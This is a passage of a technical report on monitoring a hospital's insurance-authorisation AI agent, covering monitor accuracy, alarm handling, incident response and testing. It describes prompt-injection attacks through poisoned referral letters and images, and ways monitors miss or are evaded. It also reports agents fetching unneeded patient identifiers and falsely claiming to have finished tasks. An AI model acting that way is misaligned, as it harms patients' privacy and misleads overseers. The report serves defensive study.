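Checking only the statements in the draft would miss anything the agent left out. The monitor must also check that each relevant diagnosis, drug and abnormal result in the chart appears in the draft. *VERGE* (2026), a system for finding symptoms of colorectal cancer in clinical notes, has a related safeguard. Before it accepts that a finding is absent, it searches the whole note for text suggesting that the finding is present.

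Exact quotations make statements easier to check. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a test in which a program confirms that each quotation appears word for word in the source, and a language model judges whether it supports the claim. This helps catch facts the agent invents, but not false statements planted in the source, because the agent could quote the false line in the referral letter exactly. The hospital therefore has to prevent outside text from being used as evidence for its own claims.

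Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, measured how much this separation matters. Their defence sorts the sentences of a record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgement may have influenced the system's decision, a language model checks every judgement against the findings alone. The defence removes the judgements that fail this check, and the system decides again.

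On 591 medical exam questions, planted text changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice in 22% to 61% of cases, depending on the system. The rate was 4% to 7% with the defence and 10% to 24% with PromptArmor, the best existing filter. A false note citing expert consensus succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases, up from 10%, when the checker could use the whole record as evidence, including the planted text.

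Adding more models that read the same text does not reliably protect against injected instructions. Sakib and colleagues found that teams of AI agents discussing a case were not consistently safer than one model, because the planted passage reached every member. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, had found a similar problem with 2024 models. They hid instructions in medical images to make models overlook tumours, then asked a second copy of each model to look for malicious content. This check did not protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core.

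Attackers who could see the system's answer and rewrite their text up to five times still succeeded against the separated check in 27% to 35% of cases. The check was also weaker on written recommendations, which resemble hospital work more closely than exam questions do. On MPIB's 582 poisoned-document cases, it cut one system's harmful answers from 154 to 82.

The defence can also discard sound advice. In one setup, adding a true specialist note raised accuracy from 89% to 98%, but with the defence on, accuracy reached only 93%. On the hardest questions, the defence lowered accuracy with a true note from 83% to 52%. Specialists often know things that a checking model cannot confirm, so a hospital should flag unsupported judgements for human review instead of deleting them.

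Numbers and codes need less interpretation. Kearns proposes that the application write values from trusted tools into the report after the model has finished, so that planted text cannot change them. A monitor would then compare the model's prose with those values. Kearns did not test this method, but the authorisation agent could use it for dates, diagnosis codes and laboratory results held in FHIR fields.

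A monitor that compares prose with fields will raise some alarms even without an attacker. In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a language model rewrote patient records as prose and then extracted the values from that prose. In 4.6% of the records, fewer than 90% of the fields matched the original. At that rate, a monitor with the same cut-off would flag 92 of the authorisation agent's 2,000 daily forms.

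### What a clinician can catch

There is little measured evidence on human review, and most of it is discouraging. Hauke and colleagues had two physicians judge 234 of Gemma's answers without seeing the source material. The physicians flagged almost none of the answers in the omission task. They did better when a drug instruction was hidden in a medical image, flagging on average 87% and 74% of the answers for the two forms of the attack. Many of those answers contained something odd, such as the reference to a prescribing note, whereas a missing diagnosis leaves no visible sign in the answer.

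Clusmann and colleagues recommend that human experts double-check critical decisions, but did not test how well this works. Review by clinicians with the chart open should work better, especially for catching omissions, but neither study measured it, and the size of the benefit is unknown.

Reading every draft alongside the chart would also take too long, since 2,000 forms a day at three minutes each would need 100 hours of work. Access monitoring therefore needs an automatic check of each draft against the record, and a clinician should review the statements and omissions it flags. The reviewer should see each flagged item next to the relevant passage and its author's name. For text that directly guides treatment, such as a discharge summary, a clinician should review the whole draft against the chart before it takes effect, even if the check flags nothing.

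Neither the check nor the reviewer can correct a false finding that the record gives them no reason to doubt. Sakib and colleagues say their defence cannot handle altered findings, such as a changed laboratory value. If the referral letter for patient 4711 falsely reports a fever and an abnormal blood test, the suspected infection will look well supported. To detect this, the hospital would have to get the test result from the laboratory that produced it, or examine the patient again.

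## How accurate the monitor must be and what to do when it raises an alarm

A monitor that sends suspicious tasks to a person helps only if that person has time to review them. When attacks are rare, the reviewer spends most of that time on false alarms.

### Why most alarms will be false

The authorisation agent handles 2,000 tasks a day. Assume that attackers compromise 1 task in 10,000, or one every five days, and that the monitor has a recall of 96% and a false-positive rate of 3.3%, as TraceAegis did with its best model. On an average day, the monitor flags:

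- 2,000 × 0.0001 × 0.96 ≈ 0.19 bad tasks
- 2,000 × 0.9999 × 0.033 ≈ 66 normal tasks

Only about one alarm in 345 is true. With base rate b, recall R and false-positive rate F, precision P is:

P = bR / [bR + (1 − b)F]

For half of all alarms to be true, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so F = bR/(1 − b) ≈ 0.000096, or about 1 in 10,400. The false-positive rate must therefore be about as low as the base rate. Improving recall without lowering the false-positive rate hardly helps, since even a monitor that caught every attack would raise 330 false alarms for each true one.

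| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 66 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 20 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 49% |

The base rate is a guess and could change overnight. If one clinic sent 20 poisoned letters on the same day, the monitor would catch about 19 of them, and nearly a quarter of that day's alarms would be true. Reviewers should therefore start with alarms that share a sender or a passage of text.

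### Adding a slower second check

A hospital can run a quick check on every task and a slower one only on the tasks the first one flags. Suppose the second check has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If the errors of the two checks are independent, recall falls to 0.96 × 0.90 = 86%, but the false-positive rate falls to 0.033 × 0.01 = 0.033%. The hospital would get about two false alarms every three days, and one alarm in five would be true.

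Independence is a strong assumption. When an insurer changes its form, both checks are more likely to flag the agent's normal work. So the second check may wrongly flag only 1% of all normal tasks but a much larger share of those the first check has already flagged.

| Share of the first check's false alarms that the second upholds | False alarms a day | True alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.7 | 1 in 5 |
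| 20% | 13 | 1 in 77 |
| 30% (greatest possible overlap) | 20 | 1 in 117 |

Here, overlap has little effect on recall, which stays between 86% and 90%. But when either check can stop a call on its own, shared blind spots let more attacks through.

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend several independent layers of defense so that one failure does not compromise the whole system. They propose that, after deployment, a hospital authenticate users, limit their request rate, screen incoming text, check each tool call against the model's permitted scope, and send high-impact actions to a person. These layers use different evidence, so their errors should overlap less than those of two classifiers given the same letter. Goh and colleagues say the framework still needs validation in real hospitals, and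 they give no error rates for the layers.

A hospital can avoid the assumption by measuring both checks together. In Anthropic's test of its two-stage judge, the second stage upheld about 5% of the first stage's false alarms, according to a summary by the blog gu-log (2026). At that rate, about 3 of the authorisation agent's 66 daily false alarms would remain. The test used coding work, so a hospital would need to measure its own rate.

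### How many alarms staff can review

Hospital privacy offices already have more alerts than they can examine. In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) analysed 56 working days of access logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Staff made about 192,000 distinct accesses a day. Rules that flagged, for example, an employee opening the chart of a neighbour, a colleague or someone with the same surname produced about 461 alerts a day.

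The researchers modelled audit budgets of 30, 50 and 70 alerts a day, or between 7% and 15% of the total. They assumed these budgets rather than counting how many alerts Vanderbilt's staff reviewed. Even so, 66 false alarms from a single agent would use up the 50-alert budget before anyone looked at an alert about staff.

The number of alerts depends heavily on what counts as suspicious. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* describes a monitoring system at another academic medical centre that looked for staff who opened a chart without being on the patient's care team or having permission. It flagged 444 employees in the first seven months of 2018, about two a day. This figure counts employees rather than alerts, so it is not directly comparable with Vanderbilt's, but it suggests that checking whether staff had a reason to open a chart can produce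 a much shorter list than checking for a shared surname or address.

Clinical alerts provide more evidence on alarm fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because alerts are so frequent. In *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, a primary-care clinician described receiving 60 to 70 alerts a day and spending two to three minutes on each. At that pace, the agent's 66 false alarms would take about 2.2 to 3.3 hours to review, and reading an agent's trace may well take longer than reading a test result. *The Impact of Visualization Dashboards on Quality of Care and Clinician Satisfaction* cites a 2013 survey of nearly 2,600 primary-care providers, in which 70% said they received more alerts than they could manage and 30% said they had missed test results in a way that delayed care.

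Alarms may go unreviewed even when there are few of them. *Automated informatics may increase the detection rate of suspicious cases* describes software that flagged possible victims of human trafficking among hospital patients. The software raised only one to eight alerts a day, but the reviewer examined about 43% of them over 23 months. The pandemic had pulled the reviewer into direct patient care, and in September 2020 nobody reviewed any alerts. A hospital needs a named substitute for whoever reviews its agent alarms.

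People also tend to approve what software asks them to approve. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts, although most of the commands are probably safe. According to the software site Hyrax, the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. This suggests that people think more carefully about one question covering a whole task than about a dozen questions on single calls, although a plan may also give them more to disagree with.

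### Choosing a response for each action

An alarm need not stop the agent. The hospital can choose among five responses:

- **Log:** record the alarm and let the call run.
- **Ask the user:** have the person who gave the agent its task confirm the call.
- **Hold:** keep the call waiting until a reviewer decides.
- **Block:** refuse the call and tell the agent why, or pass the task to staff.
- **Withdraw credentials:** cancel the agent's access to hospital systems.

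NEXUS, the plan checker, uses a similar scale for whole plans. Asking the user works only if there is one, and the authorisation agent has none because it works from a queue. Even when there is a user, someone who pasted in the suspicious text may approve its consequences without noticing them.

The right choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be true and on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true. Blocking is better than letting the call run if:

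p × cost of a wrong pass > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong block

With the single check, the probability p that an alarm is real is 1 in 345, so blocking is justified only if a wrong pass does more than 344 times as much harm as a wrong block. With two independent checks, the threshold falls to about four times. An alarm from a written rule can justify stronger action than one from a learned baseline, because normal work should almost never break a rule such as "open only this patient's chart".

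Delaying a request for a routine back scan by an hour probably does no harm, but blocking a discharge letter can keep a patient in a bed that someone in the emergency department needs, and blocking an antibiotic order can be dangerous. The table gives a starting point for responding to an alarm from a statistical monitor or a language model, and to a clear breach of a written rule.

| Action | If the monitor wrongly blocks it | If the monitor wrongly passes it | Uncertain alarm | Clear rule breach |
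|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent lacks information it needs | A privacy incident, worse if the data leaves | Log, and recheck before anything goes out | Block |
| Draft | Staff write the text themselves | Someone may sign a false statement | Mark the passage for the person signing | Hold |
| Outbound message | A late authorisation or discharge | Nobody can recall the data | Hold, with a time limit | Block and stop the task |
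| Order | A late drug or test | The patient may get the wrong treatment | Show the alarm to the clinician approving the order | Block, and let the clinician order directly |

A held call needs a deadline, because otherwise a call that nobody reviews stays blocked without anyone having decided to block it. When time runs out, a clerk should take over the form, and an urgent order should go straight to a clinician. Goh and colleagues also advise logging every blocked request, which lets the hospital find mistaken blocks.

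Some actions should wait for a person's approval even when the monitor raises no alarm. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) lists changes to the patient record, clinical orders, messages to patients, billing submissions, access to records beyond the immediate clinical context, and anything hard to reverse. For its highest risk tier, the guide calls for approval of each such action. For medium-risk agents, it allows pre-approved routine actions with periodic review.

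Sending a form is irreversible, so a strict reading of the guidance for high-risk agents would require 2,000 approvals a day for the authorisation agent, too many for careful review. The agent doesn't fit the medium tier either, because that tier is meant for agents with limited access to patient data and this one reads whole charts. A hospital could reasonably let forms go out automatically when the recipient, data types and number of attachments all match limits that staff have approved, and require a person to approve the rest. But it should record this as an exception to the high-risk guidance and name the person responsible for it.

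Withdrawing the agent's credentials is appropriate when a token has been stolen or the same attack appears in several tasks. Doing it automatically after every alarm would shut the agent down dozens of times a day. It would also let anyone easily disrupt the hospital by sending a letter that contains an obvious prompt injection. If the agent gets a separate short-lived token for each task, the hospital can cancel one task's token and leave the other tasks running. It should also block the cancelled token at the API gateway, because some systems keep accepting a token until it expires.

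### Emergency override

US rules require hospitals to have a procedure for reaching patient data in an emergency (45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(ii)). Many hospitals give staff an override called "break the glass", after the covers on fire alarms. The user enters a reason, the chart opens, and the system flags the access in the log for possible review.

Vanderbilt announced such a policy in 2018 for celebrities and other patients of public interest. According to Yan and colleagues, a pop-up warning asks for a justification, and the user can then go ahead or stop. In three months of the hospital's alert logs, users who received a warning stopped 18.6% of the time. The logs do not show how many of them were snooping and how many had a good reason but were put off by the warning.

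An override for staff relies on the threat of an audit to deter misuse. In one model, an employee who looks up someone with the same surname gains 400 points if nobody checks and loses 2,000 if an auditor does. If θ is the chance of an audit, snooping stops being worthwhile when 2,000θ > 400(1 − θ), or when θ exceeds one in six. The point values are an expert's estimates, but the example shows how a small audit team can deter more misuse than it has time to investigate.

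None of this works on an AI agent. It has no job to lose, and a language model can write a plausible justification for opening any chart, or planted text could supply one. The agent could also use the override thousands of times before anyone read the first entry.

An agent should be able to request an override but never grant one to itself, which fits the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guidance that agents must not expand their own access. The best case for an exception is an emergency in which all the staff are busy. For example, an agent helping a resuscitation team might need a drug allergy from a restricted psychiatric record. Even then, a clinician is present and can break the glass, overriding the restriction with one action. The system can then open that patient's chart to the agent for, say, an hour, and record the clinician as the person who authorised it.

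Staff need a second kind of override for when the monitor is wrong. The safest version lets a clinician carry out the blocked action directly in the EHR. A button that switches the monitor off would remove protection from every other task.

### After a confirmed alarm

Suppose a reviewer confirms at 10:40 that the referral letter for patient 4711 made the agent open patient 4712's notes at 10:14. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide sets out what should happen next. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, refers hospitals to this guide in *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026).

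The hospital first stops the agent. The guide requires a way to interrupt a task partway through, hold pending actions, and preserve the agent's state, all without harming patients. It also requires more than one authorised person to approve high-impact uses of the off switch. The monitor should therefore be able to halt a single task by itself, while two people, on call day and night, should decide whether to shut down the whole agent. In this case, they should at least pause every task that includes a document from the same clinic.

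Before they repair or restart anything, staff must save the trace, the original letter, the model and prompt versions, and the gateway and EHR audit logs for the period. If a vendor hosts the agent, the hospital should immediately ask the vendor for a copy of this evidence and ask it to stop any automatic deletion.

To find the affected patients, investigators need to establish whose data or care was involved, which decisions relied on the agent's work, and how long the exposure lasted. The exposure began when the first poisoned letter arrived, which may have been weeks before the alarm. Investigators should search all incoming documents for similar text, then check every call in the tasks that used a matching document. They can't rely on past alarms, because a monitor with 96% recall misses one attack in 25. They should also look for forms with altered content, since the patients on those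 forms may have had a scan refused or approved on false grounds.

The privacy officer then judges whether the hospital must notify anyone. US law presumes that an impermissible use or disclosure is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data was compromised (45 CFR 164.402). The officer must consider at least the type of data, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. If the monitor stopped the email, patient 4712's notes reached only the agent and perhaps a vendor with a duty of confidentiality, so the hospital may be able to show that the probability is low. If the email went out, the hospital will almost certainly have to notify the patient.

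The hospital must notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach (45 CFR 164.404). If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must tell the federal health department within the same period. A breach also counts as discovered on the day the hospital would have known of it with reasonable diligence, so the 60 days could start with an alarm that nobody read. In the European Union, the GDPR generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

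Meanwhile, the insurance requests keep arriving. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to prepare one by hand, 2,000 requests would take 667 hours, a full day's work for more than 80 clerks. Few hospitals that had automated this work would still have that many. The Health Sector Coordinating Council calls for a written manual procedure, tested at least once a year, and enough trained staff to keep it going for a defined period. It warns that people lose skills they no longer use. The procedure should say which requests can wait and which come first, such as those for cancer treatment or for patients waiting to leave hospital.

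Before the agent returns to work, the guide requires the hospital to find and fix the cause, retest the agent, and have clinicians check whether any patient needs follow-up. Deleting the letter may not be enough, because Goh and colleagues warn that staff can mistake a fault planted during a model's training for an attack on the running system. Such a fault can leave ordinary test scores unchanged and survive later safety training. If the agent opens the wrong charts again in tasks without planted text, the hospital should suspect the model itself and replace it with one whose origin it can verify.

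## Testing the monitor before and after it goes live

Before a hospital relies on a monitor, it needs to know which attacks the monitor catches and how much ordinary work it interrupts. Published results cannot show this for the hospital's own agent and documents, so the hospital has to test the monitor itself, first on simulated records and then on live traffic.

### Stating the harms to be caught

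The test should start from a written list of harms, each defined so that a program can detect it from the trace. For the authorisation agent, the list might include opening another patient's chart, sending data to an unknown recipient, attaching notes the insurer did not ask for, and changing a diagnosis on the form. The hospital should set an acceptable miss rate for each harm before it has any results, because it is easy to justify a disappointing figure afterwards.

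The definitions must cover the agent's calls as well as its final answer. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) planted marker values in place of names, phone numbers and other identifiers in 100 synthetic patient records. Five models then worked on clinical tasks that needed no identifiers, such as staging kidney disease. All but Claude Opus 4.8 fetched identifiers in at least some runs. Three models still fetched them under the strictest written policy. Between 48% and 93% of those calls, depending on the model, left no marker in the answer, so a test that checked only answers would have missed them.

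The list should also include necessary work that the agent skips. When Opus 4.8 was told to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary, it skipped 15.4% of the lookups that other tasks required.

### Building normal and abnormal traces

The hospital can produce normal traces by rerunning past requests, as it does to build a baseline for a new version. The simplest way to make abnormal ones is to copy a correct trace and change one thing. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs on MedAgentBench, Stanford's simulated EHR, covering eight kinds of error. In 60 of them, a call used another patient's number. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to show whether a monitor reacts to any change at all.

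Six language models judged the originals and copies separately. Of n pairs, let b₁₀ be the number in which a judge flags only the faulty copy, and b₀₁ the number in which it flags only the original. Ghafouri's score is:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

This score equals recall minus the false-positive rate on those pairs. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random scores 0 on average. Judges given only the task and the final answer flagged 56% of correct runs and scored −0.01 on errors that left the answer unchanged. When they were also given the tool calls and the EHR's responses, they scored 0.81 on the same errors and flagged 7% of correct runs.

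An agent that obeys planted text may make further calls, which edited copies cannot show. The hospital therefore also needs to test attacks on a working agent, with text planted wherever outside text can enter. These tests should include a compromised tool server because, as Kearns notes, a list of permitted tools does not detect a server that changes what a permitted tool does. The normal set also needs some unusual but harmless cases, such as a genuine request from an insurer for 20 notes.

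### Simulated record systems

Two public systems, *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) and *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, May 2026), let a hospital test agents without exposing its own patients' data. Both use de-identified Stanford records with invented names.

| | MedAgentBench | PhysicianBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300, in 10 categories | 100, adapted from real specialist consultations |
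| Records | 100 patients and 785,207 records on one server | A separate server for each task, loaded with that patient's record |
| Tools | 9 FHIR functions | 13 FHIR tools and one that writes files |
| Length of a task | At most 8 rounds | 27 tool calls on average |
| Free-text clinical notes | No | Yes |
| Orders and other changes | Checked but not carried out | Carried out and stored |
| Scoring | Answers compared with a reference, orders checked by rules | 670 checkpoints, graded by code, a language model or both |

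Both score how well an agent does its work, but neither includes attacks or scores unauthorised access. Jiang and colleagues state that their server has "no security implementation or enterprise logging".

To test a monitor, a hospital would have to add logins with limited permissions, an audit log, outside documents with planted text, a destination for stolen data, and a check on whether each attacker's goal was met. PhysicianBench would also need more patients on each server, because an agent that tried to open another patient's chart would find nothing. Either system would need authorisation tasks, much as Ghafouri had to write 15 medication tasks for MedAgentBench because only three of the original 300 required a drug order. A second version of MedAgentBench adds 300 multi-step tasks, according to *Medmarks* (2026).

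PhysicianBench is better for testing a monitor's blocks, because the agent's changes take effect. However, GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models in the PhysicianBench paper, completed only 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% in all three attempts. A failed task is therefore weak evidence that the monitor caused the failure, unless the hospital has also run the agent several times without the monitor.

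*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a third platform, which does include attacks on medical agents. Privacy violations were comparatively hard to induce, but optimised attacks made agents ignore a patient's allergy in 67% to 87% of cases. A hospital that tested only for data theft would miss this weakness.

### Keeping some attacks and workflows out of training

If the monitor learns from examples, the hospital must test it on kinds of attack that are absent from its training data. A random split can put the same kinds of attack in both the training and test sets, which can inflate the results. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured this effect on a classifier that detects malicious prompts from a model's activations. The area under its ROC curve was 0.997 on an ordinary test set, but 0.912 on a data set left out of training entirely. This means the chance that a random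 harmful prompt scores lower than a random harmless one rises from 0.3% to 8.8%.

The hospital might train its monitor on instructions planted in referral letters and test it on instructions planted in insurers' rules. It should also reserve a whole workflow, such as cancer-drug requests, for testing. Staff must choose the alarm threshold before they look at the test data. Once they have used that data to adjust the monitor, it becomes training data, and they need a new test set.

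### Measuring by task as well as by call

The hospital should report the share of bad calls flagged, the share of attacked tasks with at least one alarm, and the share of attacked tasks in which the alarm came before the harm. For example, suppose planted text makes the agent read patient 4712's notes and then email them out, and the monitor stops only the email. Its recall is 50% by call and 100% by task, but it didn't prevent the wrongful read. The hospital should also count false alarms by task, because staff have to deal with each interrupted task.

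An average over all harms can also hide a serious gap. With full traces, Ghafouri's judges caught 84% of faults on average, but they caught 98% of wrong-patient errors and only 49% of misreported clinical values. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, all of which the five other judges caught.

### How many test cases are enough

If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

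m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Attacks, all caught | True miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The same formula applies to false alarms. For half the authorisation agent's alarms to be true, the false-positive rate has to be roughly 1 in 10,000. To show that the rate is below this, the hospital needs about 30,000 normal tasks without an alarm, which takes 15 days at 2,000 tasks a day. If there is one false alarm, it needs about 47,000 tasks, or 24 days. The monitor also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. With a true rate of 1 in 100,000, it would have about a 74% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a false alarm.

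These figures assume that the cases are independent. Fifty letters that reword the same five instructions may provide little more evidence than five attacks, and if the monitor catches all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. Ghafouri accounted for related cases by keeping all the runs of a task together when calculating the margins of error.

### Comparing the monitor with chance

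Any monitor that flags enough tasks will catch some attacks by chance, so a fair test compares it with flagging the same number of tasks at random. If 50 of 1,000 test tasks are attacks and a monitor flags 100 tasks, random flagging would catch five attacks on average. Catching eight would be only weak evidence that the monitor does better than chance.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, April 2026, since revised) made this comparison with agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The monitor made an agent abstain from answering after a second failed call or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. It was meant to catch wrong answers rather than attacks, but the method suits both.

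On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor abstained on a third, and the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 56% to 33%. Random abstention at the same rate would have cut it to 37%. This small advantage depended on scoring answers by a crude text match with reference answers. Gurram then wrote a stricter checker that recomputed the correct tool results, and applied it to the 475 tasks where this was possible. Without the monitor, the agent had answered 70% of these wrongly. The monitor abstained on 186 of them and avoided 100 wrong answers, fewer than the 130 or so expected from abstaining on 186 at random.

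At equal coverage (the same share of tasks answered), the monitor did no better than chance. Some of the shortfall may be noise, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini get different marks on about 15% of tasks. The models are also old (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and three small open-weight models), so the results are weak evidence about current agents. They do show how easily a monitor can look useful. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that this monitor reduced errors on every model that called tools, and Gurram withdrew the claim after the reanalysis.

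### Running silently, then blocking one action type at a time

Once the monitor has passed its tests on simulated records, the hospital can connect it to live traffic and have it record what it would have done without stopping any calls. Reliable written rules, such as the patient rule, should already be blocking calls by then so that patients have some protection. Staff should check each alarm the monitor records the same day, in case it is real.

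Running the monitor silently measures the false-positive rate on real letters, the delay per call and the reviewers' workload. It cannot measure recall, because attacks are rare and nobody will know about the ones the monitor misses. If attackers compromise 1 task in 10,000, 30,000 tasks contain about three attacks. The hospital should send its own poisoned letters about invented patients through the live queue, with a mailbox it controls as the attacker's address. A person should also check a random sample of unflagged tasks, though even 300 clean ones would show only that fewer than about 1% are bad.

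Blocking should then start with one type of action, so that staff can tell which change caused any trouble. For the authorisation agent, outgoing forms are a good first choice, because wrongly letting one through does more harm than a short delay. Blocking can extend to reads next. If an agent also places drug orders, those should come last, since wrongly blocking one could harm a patient.

At each stage, the hospital could apply blocking to a random tenth of requests, or 200 a day, and use the rest to measure how long requests take without it. The hospital should decide in advance when to switch blocking off, such as when an urgent form is held past its deadline.

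### How a test can mislead

Synthetic anomalies are often too easy to detect, as are the planted instructions in some injection benchmarks. The hospital can check for this by running a simple rule, such as a cap on calls or records, through the same test as the monitor. If the rule does almost as well as the monitor, that is a sign the anomalies are too easy.

Abnormal cases are also usually far more common in tests than in real use, which inflates precision. In Ghafouri's test, faulty runs outnumbered correct ones by two to one. At the same error rates, 25% of the best judge's warnings would be right if only 1% of runs were faulty, and only about one warning in 300 would be right if 1 run in 10,000 were faulty.

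A model that judges its own traces may overlook its own kind of mistake. If so, its recall should change on traces from another model, but the comparison works only if the faults are similar. Ghafouri's judges caught 10 percentage points fewer faults in runs by their own model family, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for fault type. Adding more judges is not a reliable fix. All six judges together scored about 0.85, against 0.81 for the best one, because their errors largely overlapped.

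Replaying recorded calls cannot show how an agent reacts to a block. A test has this limitation if its log shows no new calls after a refusal. Lee and colleagues tested several checks on 5,188 identifier lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed, 1,356 of them unnecessary. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, no unnecessary lookups got through, and 0.6% of the necessary ones failed. But the judge's instructions contained the same criterion the researchers had used to label the lookups, and the agent never had a chance to retry.

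A blocked agent might try another tool, give up, or falsely claim to have finished. In one of Gurram's tests, agents reported results without any tool call having run in up to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model, largely because the surrounding program accepted a call and a final answer in the same output. The hospital should let blocked agents run to the end of the task on a simulator, then compare what they report with what they did.

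Drift, a gradual or sudden change in the agent's behaviour, can make an old test result worthless. It often changes the number of alarms, and a fall deserves as much attention as a rise. When Gurram gave GPT-4o-mini the exact format each tool expected, most of its malformed calls disappeared. The part of the monitor that counted failed calls then fired on only 2.7% of traces, and the monitor as a whole did worse than random abstention. Staff who watched only the number of alarms could have taken the drop as a good sign.

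### When to retest

The hospital should repeat the full test whenever the agent's model, prompt or tools change, the monitor's model or threshold changes, or the agent takes on a new kind of task. After a smaller change, such as an EHR upgrade or a new insurer form, it can run the monitor on a fixed set of attacks and a few thousand recent requests, then repeat the full test if the results shift. The hospital should add any attack that the monitor missed in real use to the fixed set. Attackers will change their methods even if the hospital changes nothing, so a test with new attacks every few months is sensible.

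A vendor may update a hosted model without telling anyone. To notice this quickly, the hospital could draw 20 poisoned letters about invented patients at random from its attack set each day and send them through the live system. If the monitor normally misses 4% of them, four or more misses would occur by chance on fewer than 1% of days, so that many misses in a day should prompt a full retest.

A planned update to the agent creates a gap in protection, because the monitor has to run silently again while it is tested on the new version's behaviour. The old version should keep handling most of the queue until the new one has passed, and a clerk should approve every form before the new version sends it.
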